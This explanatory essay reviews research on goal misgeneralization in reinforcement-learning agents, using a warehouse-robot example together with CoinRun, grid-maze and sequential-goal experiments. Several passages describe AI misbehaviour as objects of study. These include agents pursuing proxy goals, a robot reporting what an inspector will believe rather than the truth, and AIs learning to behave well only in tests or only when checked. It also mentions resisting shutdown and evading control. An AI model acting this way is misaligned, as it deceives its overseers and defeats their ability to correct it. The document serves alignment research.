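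This reply applies better to exploration than to taking power from people. An agent can explore in almost every task, and exploring rarely conflicts with anything else it has learned to do. Most training tasks give it no chance to resist shutdown or take over a computer, so training can't reinforce those actions just because they would be useful. In the OLMo-3 study, answers showing this kind of behaviour became less common by the end of reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli themselves note that reward changes a network without ensuring that the agent will pursue reward outside training.

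### Which kind of "faster" each argument supports

The counting argument is the best reason to expect general strategies earlier in training. It also suggests that learning them takes fewer distinct tasks. If the company picked 50 of its 1,000 kinds of order at random, exploring would matter in about 45 of them, but there would be a 60% chance that none included the upright condition. The argument doesn't show that exploration will work on tasks further from those in training, because it is only about rewards within training.

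The argument about discovering mistakes mainly supports the claim that strategies carry further. An agent that keeps learning can fix its strategies in a new building while its proxy goal stays the same. Within training, more practice won't correct a proxy that always earns full reward, so the argument implies that the agent would never learn the intended goal, rather than learn it late.

The world-model theorem doesn't directly support any of the three readings, because it assumes that the agent already achieves the goals it is given. At most, it makes the claim about fewer tasks more plausible, since a small set of suitable goals can require knowledge that is useful for many other goals.

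Instrumental convergence supports the claim about earlier learning only through the counting argument, by explaining why so many tasks reward the same behaviour. It also gives a reason to expect strategies like exploring to remain useful in new situations, even to an agent with the wrong goal. But the agent may lack the skill to carry out a useful strategy. For example, a robot that can't climb ramps can't explore the upper floor, even if doing so would help it.

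## Why might breadth force an agent to represent its goal?

Counting which behaviours earn reward can also favour the goal, because exploring helps the warehouse robot with most kinds of order, but reading the order helps with all of them. If a program picks each order without regard to the building, the robot can't infer the order from the building, so no fixed habit earns much reward. By this argument, wide training should teach an agent early to use the goal it is given. The argument is convincing when nothing else in the world indicates the right target, but it covers only the stated goal, not what the designers wanted but didn't state.

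### What a robot loses by ignoring its orders

Suppose the warehouse has K docks, each order is equally likely to name any of them, and the robot can make one delivery per episode. A goal-blind robot picks the right dock with probability 1/K, whether it always drives to dock 1 or chooses at random. A robot that reads its orders and delivers reliably earns 1. The cost of ignoring the order is therefore

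cost = 1 − 1/K

This is 0.5 with two docks, 0.9 with ten and 0.995 with 200. An agent that doesn't know its goal does worse as goals are added, though most of the decline comes from the first few.

Reading its orders also affects how much reward the robot gets from its other skills. Suppose the robot reaches the dock it is heading for on a share s of its attempts. Its average reward is s if it reads its orders and s/K if it is goal-blind, where K is the number of docks. With ten docks, raising s from 0 to 0.9 adds 0.9 to the reward of a robot that reads its orders, but only 0.09 to that of a goal-blind robot. General strategies therefore add little reward until the robot uses its goal, which is a reason to doubt that it will learn them long before it learns to use the goal. The benefit of reading orders also depends on the robot's other skills. If it reaches the dock it is heading for on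 only 5% of its attempts, learning to read adds just 0.045 to its reward.

The calculation assumes that the robot gets only one try. If it can observe its reward and keep trying docks until one gives a reward, it can do quite well without reading its orders. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the robot reaches its first dock at step 100, and each further dock takes ten more steps. Trying the ten docks in a fixed sequence then earns it about 66% of what a robot that reads its orders would get. Ignoring its orders now loses it about a third of the return, compared with nine-tenths when it has only one try. An agent like AdA, which can see its reward and try again, therefore has less reason to read its goal than the 2021 XLand agents had.

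Those earlier agents fit the argument fairly well. They could infer little about their goals from their worlds, and when the researchers switched the goal partway through an episode, the agents pursued the new one.

### A lamp that is usually right

Now suppose a lamp lights up over one dock in every episode, and 95% of the time that dock is the one named in the order. This table gives the average reward for three robots that can all deliver reliably.

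| Number of docks | Ignores order and lamp | Follows the lamp | Reads the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 1 |

Adding docks doesn't affect the robot that follows the lamp. With ten docks, it already collects 0.85 of the 0.9 that a goal-blind robot misses, and the company can build another 190 without making the lamp any less rewarding to follow. The lamp also makes the robot's other skills useful before it can read, so the robot can now learn them before it learns the goal.

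Early in training, a robot may even earn more reward by following the lamp than by reading the order. If it reads the dock number correctly 90% of the time, it earns 0.9 on average by relying on its reading and 0.95 by following the lamp. Reading earns more only once its accuracy passes 95%.

The remaining 5% of orders still matter. If the robot needs 1,000 relevant orders to learn a habit, as in the previous example, it will see 1,000 misleading lamps within about 20,000 orders. If the lamp is wrong only once in 1,000 orders, that will take about a million orders. The threshold of 1,000 is made up, but researchers have measured real thresholds in simple agents.

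The 1/K argument therefore depends on the goal being independent of everything else the agent can see. A large number of goals doesn't guarantee this. Developers who advertise millions of tasks should also say how well an agent could guess each task's target without reading the instructions.

### Why variety might favour planning

A robot might read every order and still respond with a stored routine. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect varied training to produce more than stored routines. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A network that does this must represent some goal, because it has to score the plans against something.

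Their argument compares two ways of finding a good policy. Training can tune habits in advance, or the trained agent can search for a good action once it sees its situation. Habits have to serve every situation the agent might meet, while a search can concentrate on the one it is in. Suppose there are N situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training provides P bits of selection in total, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building an agent that can do x bits of searching in each situation uses up f(x) of them. The selection available in each situation is then

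selection per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term is the tuning, which training must spread across all N situations. The second is the agent's own search, which it can use in full in each one.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best choice is x = 1, so search contributes one bit out of about 5,000. With 20 situations, the best choice is x = 10, and search contributes ten bits out of 505. With 200, the best choice is x = 100, which leaves none of the training budget for tuned habits.

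Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that every situation needs its own policy. XLand's huge number of goals came from only 212 relations, so an agent could reuse the same routines in many games. The pressure toward search comes from the number of different solutions an agent needs, which may be far smaller than the number of tasks.

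The model also doesn't predict what the agent will search for. In another example from the paper, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it earns reward for reaching a door. In these mazes, searching for routes to red things works as well as searching for routes to doors. But in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to search for red things plans an efficient route to the furniture.

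Varied training might even make such proxies more likely. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a proxy saves an agent from working out how each action serves its real goal, and that more complex environments require more of this work and offer more proxies to choose from. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To know not to stub its toe, the child would have to realise that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain would avoid stubbing its toe without having to work this out.

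They also suggest that an agent might first become competent at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, come to pursue the goal it was trained on. Training tends to develop parts of a network that are useful on their own before parts that depend on others. If picking up crates is a step toward delivering them, a robot can learn to aim at picking them up before it learns how that leads to a delivery. This is one of the few arguments directly about which comes first, though they call it informal and offer no experiment. It seems more plausible for proxies that are steps toward the goal than for unrelated cues like the lamp.

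### What variety did inside a game-playing agent

There is some evidence that variety changes what a network represents. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for about 2 billion steps on CoinRun, a game in which the agent must get past enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates a new layout for each level.

The researchers looked for interpretable features, which are patterns of activity in the network that a person can match to something in the game. They found features for coins, saws and enemies, and traced how these raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chances of success. To check that the agent used these features, they edited its weights to weaken its response to saws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of saws, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed.

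They then varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000, with two agents for each number. Agents trained on 100 levels completed 62% to 64% of new levels, and those trained on 100,000 completed over 99%. Two researchers judged what share of each network's features were interpretable. The average of their judgments rose from 20% at 100 levels to 84% at 100,000, with most of the increase coming after 1,000 levels. With only 100 levels, the network seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

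Hilton and colleagues propose a *diversity hypothesis*: interpretable features tend to develop at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. They reason that an agent doesn't need a general saw detector if it can memorise where the saws are. They consider the hypothesis "highly unproven", which seems right. The two researchers who judged whether features were interpretable could sometimes guess how many training levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. They also disagreed a lot. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

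The phrase "at that level" matters most for goals. CoinRun varied the layout of its objects but kept the same visual patterns and basic rules. The network developed features for objects, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the features they found for the patterns and rules. By analogy, varying the orders should teach the robot to represent orders, but not something that was the same in all of them.

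A clear feature for coins also doesn't show that the agent was trying to get them. The coin was always at the end of the level, so seeing one meant the agent was near its goal, whether that goal was the coin or the end of the level.

### The case that goals carry over well

Some researchers think Soares has the comparison backwards. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so an AI's ability to judge should generalize further than its ability to act.

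He points out that when developers train a language model on human preferences, the part that predicts those preferences is often a small addition to a much larger network, and it works well with little effort. He compares this to mathematics, where checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume that it is bad, but there is no equally easy fix for being unsure how to achieve something. He thinks few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones, and many come from not knowing how to improve bad ones. Young children know when things aren't going the way they want, even in new situations, long before they can do much about it.

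This reasoning applies well to the robot's orders, because recognising a crate at dock 4 takes much less skill than getting it there through unfamiliar aisles. If the robot learns to recognise a completed delivery before it learns how to make one, it would represent the goal first, and that representation might well survive the move to a new building.

But an agent can recognise an outcome without pursuing it. The robot might correctly identify the dock named in the order and still go to the lit one, because following the lamp earned it reward. A language model can likewise explain why a lie is wrong and then tell it. The example of children is also weaker than it looks, because children are born with many of their wants, whereas an agent like XLand's has to acquire a goal from training.

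Millidge acknowledges part of this gap. He writes that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in agents that act partly from learned habit. He also warns that an agent optimising directly against a learned judge may find outcomes that the judge wrongly scores highly.

Quintin Pope offers a different defence in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). He helped develop shard theory, which compares AI training to what a person learns within one lifetime, whereas Soares compares it to evolution. Pope argues that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. That is a sensible default, but it isn't enough to predict what the robot will do when the order and the lamps indicate different docks. After training with accurate lamps, a new episode could be similar to the old ones because the order names the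 same dock or because the same dock is lit, and the robot could act on either similarity.

In the comments on Ramana Kumar's post *Will capabilities generalise more*, TurnTrout objects to treating reward as the thing an AI ends up wanting. In his view, reward reshapes whatever thinking produced the last action. If developers penalise an AI whenever they catch it lying, it might become honest without ever caring about penalties, though he accepts that it could learn something else entirely. A flawed reward therefore doesn't have to produce an agent with the same flaw, but developers can't infer from this which lesson the agent has learned.

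### What never varies stays ambiguous

If the company trains its robot on all 200,000 combinations of 1,000 products and 200 docks, and no lamp reveals the right one, the robot has to read its orders. But the same kind of scanner registers every delivery, so the robot earns the same reward in all 200,000 whether its goal is to get the object to the dock or to get the object's tag to register at the dock.

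Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this situation *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let S be the set of conditions an agent trains under, U the objective it trains on and Ũ some other objective. The environment is ambiguous between the two if

best policies for U = best policies for Ũ, under every condition in S

They then prove a lemma showing that the training method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ competently in a new situation, given two assumptions. The first is that Ũ differs substantially from U, meaning that under some condition outside training, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. The second is that the method may produce any agent that behaves optimally throughout training.

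The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions. If training may produce any of the agents that look perfect, and some of them have the wrong goal, then it may produce one of those. The lemma gives no estimate of how likely this is. Real training methods are also more likely to produce some agents than others with equal reward, because networks learn some solutions more easily. This could favour the intended goal or the proxy.

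The lemma doesn't cover the lamp that is right 95% of the time either. Following that lamp isn't optimal, so the training conditions do distinguish the two goals. But real training often stops short of the optimum, so a real robot might follow the lamp anyway. This kind of near-ambiguity is probably the more common problem in practice.

Sometimes the data contain a clue to the intended goal that training can't use. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward when a light comes on, which always happens ten seconds after the agent presses a button. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light. But an agent that wants to press the button behaves the same as one that wants the light to come on, so training, which adjusts the agent according to its behaviour, can't favour either goal.

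Friedl and colleagues apply their lemma to honesty. Suppose the robot also has to report whether the goods in each crate are intact. The robot can hear the contents rattle, but the inspector who grades its reports sees only the outside of the crate. If the inspector regularly passes undented crates with broken goods inside, the robot earns the most by reporting what the inspector will think. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent will imitate the evaluator in this way.

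Perfect grading during training isn't enough either. If all the broken goods in training were in dented crates, the inspector would make no mistakes, and an honest robot would get as much reward as one that predicts the inspector. The two robots would behave differently only when an undented crate rattled. The researchers prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee that training produces the honest robot if the training method doesn't favour one optimal agent over another. Varying the products and docks wouldn't help unless some of the goods also had hidden damage and somebody checked them.

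### A perfect grasp of the wrong goal

A robot can therefore fully understand its specified goal and still deliver crushed crates. If the company switched the order to a different dock halfway through, the robot would go to the new dock and crush the crate on the way, so it would pass any test of whether it follows orders.

Training may also push the robot away from the intended goal, which is worse than leaving that goal ambiguous. The company wants nobody hurt, so it would like the robot to slow down at blind corners. If slowing down adds ten steps to a delivery, a discount factor of 0.99 cuts the return by almost 10%. If no people walk around the training warehouse, the robot gains nothing from caution in exchange. It then loses about twice as much by being careful as by following the 95% lamp, so training discourages caution more strongly than dependence on the lamp.

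The essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a truly well-meaning large AI model probably wouldn't get the best score in training, and that developers who expect good values to win may have failed to foresee what those values would lead an AI to do. This could happen in an ordinary training task, even if the AI's environment stays the same.

One commenter on Kumar's post argued that developers can't simply fix the reward whenever it fails, because their method of noticing failures will have blind spots too. The problem is real but probably smaller for obvious harms because, as another commenter pointed out, people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases and would reliably say that they don't want to be killed.

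### Varying the decisions that matter

If varied training determines only how an agent handles the things that vary, developers could vary the decisions they care about. Some alignment researchers propose generating many scenarios in which an AI must decide whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to gain power, or how to think about its own goals. They would also vary each scenario's setting, length and irrelevant details, so the AI couldn't learn to behave well only in one kind of story. For the warehouse robot, this would mean adding people, fragile goods and chances to cheat the scanner, and grading how it handled them.

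This should help wherever somebody can recognise the right decision. It makes something that was constant vary, so representing it becomes useful to the robot.

Critics worry that the scenarios will look fake. An AI that rarely meets a chance to seize power may recognise such a chance as a test, and learn to behave well only in tests. Whether a situation is real then becomes another cue, like the lamp. Developers would find this cue hard to vary, because they can't let an AI take over a real company to see what it does. The AI might also learn a narrower lesson than they intended, such as to be honest only when somebody can check.

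Another objection is that if developers had a process that reliably produced good decisions in a wide range of difficult situations, they could use it directly instead of training an AI to imitate it. The proposal's supporters reply that building the decisions into the model's weights takes fewer resources than having it consult written principles each time, and makes the decisions harder for the model to ignore. That may be true, but the AI would still learn any mistakes in the examples.

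OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers early evidence that good behaviour may not carry over very far. It compared training a model on aligned documents with training it on misaligned ones. The choice of documents made a difference on tests close to the training material, but alignment scores were about the same on more realistic tests, where the model chatted with users or acted as an agent. This was one model learning from documents, so practice at making decisions might work better, and OpenAI remains hopeful about other versions of the method.

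## What happens when a proxy and the intended goal are pulled apart?

XLand never made an agent choose between a proxy and its stated goal, but researchers have built simpler games that do. In these games, agents often kept their skills but pursued the proxy, even after training on a huge number of generated levels. Adding a small share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal usually corrected this, although the share needed varied by game.

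### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the game Hilton and colleagues used to study an agent's internal features, the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such generated levels, then moved the coin to a random place within reach to test whether the agents were pursuing the coin or the end of the level. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

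Training on more levels would probably not have helped, because none of them would have had the coin anywhere but the end of the level. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and got the moved coin in 59.13% of new ones, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the end, so an agent can pick it up in passing. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and they report that it ran straight past coins.

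Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. When the coin was randomly placed in only 2% of levels, the agents missed it far less often, and they missed it even less as that share grew. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment but placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. Their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

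Langosco and colleagues also found that different parts of one agent had learned different proxies. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

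Neither part had learned to value the coin. This is a reason to be careful with XLand's value estimates, since an agent's estimate of future reward can be a poor predictor of what it will do.

### How a proxy can survive ordinary training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two theorems and then experiments to study why 2% of levels makes such a difference and whether 1% would have been enough. They call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return for the true goal by more than C. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so in a level with a C of 0.8, an agent that pursues the proxy can miss nearly all of the return for the true goal.

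Ordinary training tries to maximise the average return over a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it stops a little short of the maximum. Let ε be the shortfall it tolerates. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, with non-distinguishing levels making up the rest. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that behaves optimally for the proxy after deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

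average return in training ≥ best possible − ε

average return after deployment < best possible − βC

The proof follows from adding up the losses. A policy that pursues the proxy optimally loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02. The proxy-seeking policy loses at most 0.01 on average, so it counts as near-optimal. If every level after deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.8, the same policy falls short by more than 0.8. A robot following the lamp that was right 95% of the time would lose 0.05 in training, which exceeds the tolerance, so it would not count as near-optimal.

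The theorem shows only that training may produce such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out which policies are easiest for a network to learn, so they can't say how often this will happen. They also don't claim that the agent is safe when α is larger than ε.

### Training against the worst levels

The second theorem concerns a different training objective called *minimax expected regret*. An adversary, which is another part of the training program, chooses the levels on which the agent has the most regret, and training tries to make that worst-case regret as small as possible. If a policy comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, then for any mix of levels from the same space,

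average return after deployment ≥ best possible − ε

With a tolerance of 0.02, the policy therefore loses at most 0.02 after deployment, even if distinguishing levels were extremely rare in the original mix. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so some policy could act optimally in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and so on average over any mix of levels. The proxy-seeking policy can't meet this limit, because the adversary would choose the levels in which that policy's regret is more than 0.8.

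Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse: any policy that stays within ε of the best possible return for every mix of levels must be one of these low-regret policies. Other training methods might produce one, but a policy with a higher worst-case regret will fall more than ε short on some mix of levels.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to produce the distinguishing levels, and the reward must correctly favour the true goal in them. If the adversary only gets within 0.05 of the highest regret it could cause, the policy may lose up to 0.07 after deployment instead of 0.02. The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see the whole level. If a crate is behind the left door in one building and the right door in another, and the robot can't tell the buildings apart, no policy can do best in both. Some regret is then unavoidable, and the agent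 may have little incentive to improve on levels where its regret is already below that amount.

Having the adversary look for high regret instead of low return also matters. When it looked for low return in one of the mazes, about 80% of the levels it stored were impossible to solve with most of the training mixes tested. The agents seldom earned any reward and did badly even on ordinary levels. An impossible level has no regret, because even the best policy fails on it.

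### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three simple worlds, each a 13-by-13 maze where the agent is a mouse. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, which is always in the top-left corner in ordinary training levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are in the same spot in ordinary levels. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

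The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. With ordinary randomization, which draws new levels from a fixed mix throughout training, the agents needed these shares to avoid misgeneralizing:

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
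| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they scored badly on the true goal but well on the proxy, so they could still get around a maze.

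Agents in the two cheese worlds trained for 200 million steps, with 256 mazes running in parallel and a new batch after every 128 steps, so each agent saw about 1.6 million mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse still learned to head for the corner when 1% of its mazes, or roughly 16,000, had the cheese placed at random.

Agents here learned skills from fewer tasks than they needed to learn the goal, but the researchers built in this difference. Every solvable maze rewarded finding a way around the walls, while only a small share rewarded telling the cheese from the corner. The result supports the counting argument, but doesn't show that goals are harder to learn than skills when training rewards both equally often.

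### Letting regret choose the levels

The researchers compared ordinary randomization with two existing methods that approximate the adversary. Robust prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains it on levels from that store. Like XLand's task filter, it chooses what the agent practises on. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

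Both methods require measuring the agent's regret on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One compares the agent's recent average return with the highest return it has achieved on the level, which developers could do in almost any simulation. The other calculates the best possible return exactly. In Keys and Chests, the exact calculation involves checking 21,600 orders for collecting keys and chests, and developers would rarely have anything like it for a realistic task.

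The regret-based methods generally worked at shares of distinguishing levels where ordinary randomization failed. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them avoided misgeneralization when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When the researchers checked why, they found that the adversary chose distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix.

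The regret-based methods took up to twice as long to run because they had to estimate regret as well as train the agent. To see whether ordinary randomization would catch up with more training, the researchers extended its run in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. The agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing when one level in 1,000 was a distinguishing level. The rarer these levels were, the less the extra training helped, and below one in 1,000 the agent still did worse than most of the regret-based agents had after 200 million steps.

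This is one of the few results on "faster" in the first sense, earlier in training. The mouse learned to move through mazes well before it learned to prefer the cheese to the dish. More training closed the gap, but only where distinguishing levels were common enough. The evidence is limited to three repeats in a single toy world.

The agents that did well weren't completely reliable either. For each method and mix in Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one saved policy in a fixed maze with the cheese in each of 122 places. Some policies went to the cheese in most places but failed in a few. An agent's goal can carry over to some new cheese positions but not to others a few squares away.

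### When the regret estimates were wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary randomization when it estimated regret from the agent's own past returns. Its adversary failed to favour distinguishing levels, where collecting spare keys would hurt the agent, so the agent got little practice in them.

The regret estimate depends on the agent having done well at least once. Suppose the mouse could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one before time ran out. Its best past return and its recent average are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0 when its true regret is about 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a high return is harder to achieve by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate tends to miss exactly the levels that matter. ACCEL's ability to edit levels apparently made this worse by giving the adversary more ways to follow the bad estimates.

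This failure seems important for more capable agents. If an agent pursues the wrong goal consistently enough, its own record won't show what it could have earned by pursuing the right one. A developer using that record to find mistakes would see little regret and might conclude that nothing needed correcting. Training a separate agent to estimate the best possible return might help, as the researchers suggest, but only if that agent doesn't learn the same proxy.

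### Keys that the agent doesn't need

Keys and Chests is also the closest test so far of whether an agent keeps pursuing a means after it stops serving the goal. A key is worth nothing by itself. In the original experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by collecting every key and opening chests along the way. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent could use only half of the keys, but it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward for no benefit.

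Sometimes the agent even tried to collect the keys it already had. The game displays them in the top-right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. Reaching this display would not help it open chests, so the agent seems to have learned to approach anything that looks like a key, whether or not it is useful. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this was easier to learn because the agent encountered keys more often than it opened chests.

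The later version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues helps explain why training doesn't quickly remove the habit. Their discount factor was 0.999, so a 20-step detour for a spare key reduces the value of each delayed chest by only about 2%. The mouse loses much more if the detour makes it run out of time, but otherwise even a distinguishing level only weakly discourages collecting one key too many. They measured the habit by the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Their distinguishing levels have at most three chests the mouse can open, so carrying more than three keys suggests it is collecting too many.

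Collecting keys helped the agent with only one goal, opening chests, while a strategy like exploring can help with many. The experiment therefore can't show whether a strategy becomes more persistent when it serves more goals. It does show that an agent can keep pursuing a step after it stops being useful, even when the reward function never rewarded that step directly.

The case is also fairly mild, because the agent went on to open chests in many episodes. It had the wrong priorities but had not abandoned the intended goal. However, a warehouse robot with a similar fault might keep returning to the charger with a nearly full battery while customers waited, or stockpile pallets that other robots needed.

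### Goals learned one after another

The experiments so far trained each agent on one fixed task. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an agent pursues after training on one goal and then another. Their agents moved through generated 8-by-8 mazes and earned reward for reaching an object, such as a red cross. Each object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, for 12 combinations in all.

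Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then copied these agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents for the main analysis. To test them, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. A new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

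Each agent had trained with only one object in the maze at a time, so nothing in training had told it how to choose between two. To see whether its choices were nevertheless consistent, the researchers gave every object an Elo score, a type of rating that chess players use. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the probability that the agent chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B)) / 400))

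An object that scores 400 points higher than another should win about 91% of the time. Brown and Young also treated "reaches neither object" as a competitor and set its score to zero, so an object's score reflects both how likely the agent is to pursue it at all and whether the agent prefers it to other objects.

The researchers calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Even in situations that training never covered, the agents behaved as though they had a fairly stable ranking of what to pursue. This is evidence that agents don't necessarily behave randomly in unfamiliar situations, and that they could pursue an unintended goal quite consistently.

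The ranking depended partly on which features the network detected most easily. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem rather than a red line 89% of the time. The two studies used different networks and drew their objects differently, so neither preference is likely to be a general rule.

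Abdel Sadek and colleagues found further evidence that visibility matters. In their main experiments, the mouse's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position only once. When they gave each position once, even ordinary randomization was somewhat robust with very few distinguishing levels. The 1% in the table therefore partly reflects how prominent they made the dish, and neither it nor CoinRun's 2% is necessarily a safe minimum for other tasks.

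### Why an early goal can persist

Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the new goal didn't involve them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more strongly, but they learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how this could happen. Suppose an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and all features start at 0. Training on an object raises the values of its two features equally until they add up to 1. An agent that trains on a red cross ends up with 0.5 for red and 0.5 for cross. If its next goal is a red ring, that object already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training adds the remaining 0.5 in equal parts, which raises red to 0.75 but ring to only 0.25.

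This agent would still prefer a black cross to a black ring, by 0.5 to 0.25, although its most recent training focused on a ring. If the two stages had come in the opposite order, it would prefer the ring. In the actual model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another.

The same thing could happen to a warehouse robot that learns to follow accurate lamps before it can read its orders. What an agent learns first could then affect its final goal, even if it later becomes able to learn something better.

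However, the order of the two stages had a fairly small effect overall. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with one kind of network and one type of maze. They tested whether early goals persist but did not measure general strategies, so we can't tell from their results whether early strategies persist.

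Agents trained on more distinct features went on to pursue more objects, which is the study's most relevant finding on the effects of variety. The range was narrow, since an agent could train on at most two colours and two shapes. An agent with one training stage had only two features and half as much practice as an agent with two stages, so comparing them would mix the effect of variety with that of longer training.

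Pursuing more objects is good only if the designers wanted an agent that goes to any object it finds. It is a problem if they wanted the agent to pursue the red ring now and leave the red cross alone. Unlike the XLand agents, these agents were not told their current goal, so they had no indication that the earlier goal no longer applied. Training on varied goals led the agents to pursue more objects, but without instructions it couldn't teach them which one to pursue at a given moment.

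### More levels, or more of the right levels

Brown and Young generated a new maze for every episode. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so each agent trained in at least 15,000 mazes per stage. But no training maze offered a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, so even this many mazes gave an agent trained on a red cross no information about which to prefer. Training on many levels does not guarantee variation in the features that distinguish two goals.

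Even when training varies the right feature, the range can be too narrow. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper-right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As they enlarged the region, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The CoinRun agent that Shah and colleagues trained needed the coin's position to vary over only the last fifth of the level. This may be because a CoinRun agent that runs to the end can miss a coin placed slightly earlier, while a maze agent that heads for the corner still gets close to any cheese in a small region around it.

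Searching for regret is attractive because developers don't need to know what the proxy is, as they would to vary the right thing deliberately. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely or swap the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then found distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization, even when the original mix contained no such levels. But someone had to let ACCEL move the cheese. If the cheese always stayed in the corner, moving walls would never produce a distinguishing level.

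The search also needs a reward that is correct in the levels it finds. The *CoinRun* paper describes a possible way around this. It reports that an agent generalized to the correct goal after it kept learning in levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward information there. This is promising for cases where developers can produce unusual situations but can't grade them, but the result comes from one method in one simple game, and the agent still had to encounter the moved coins.

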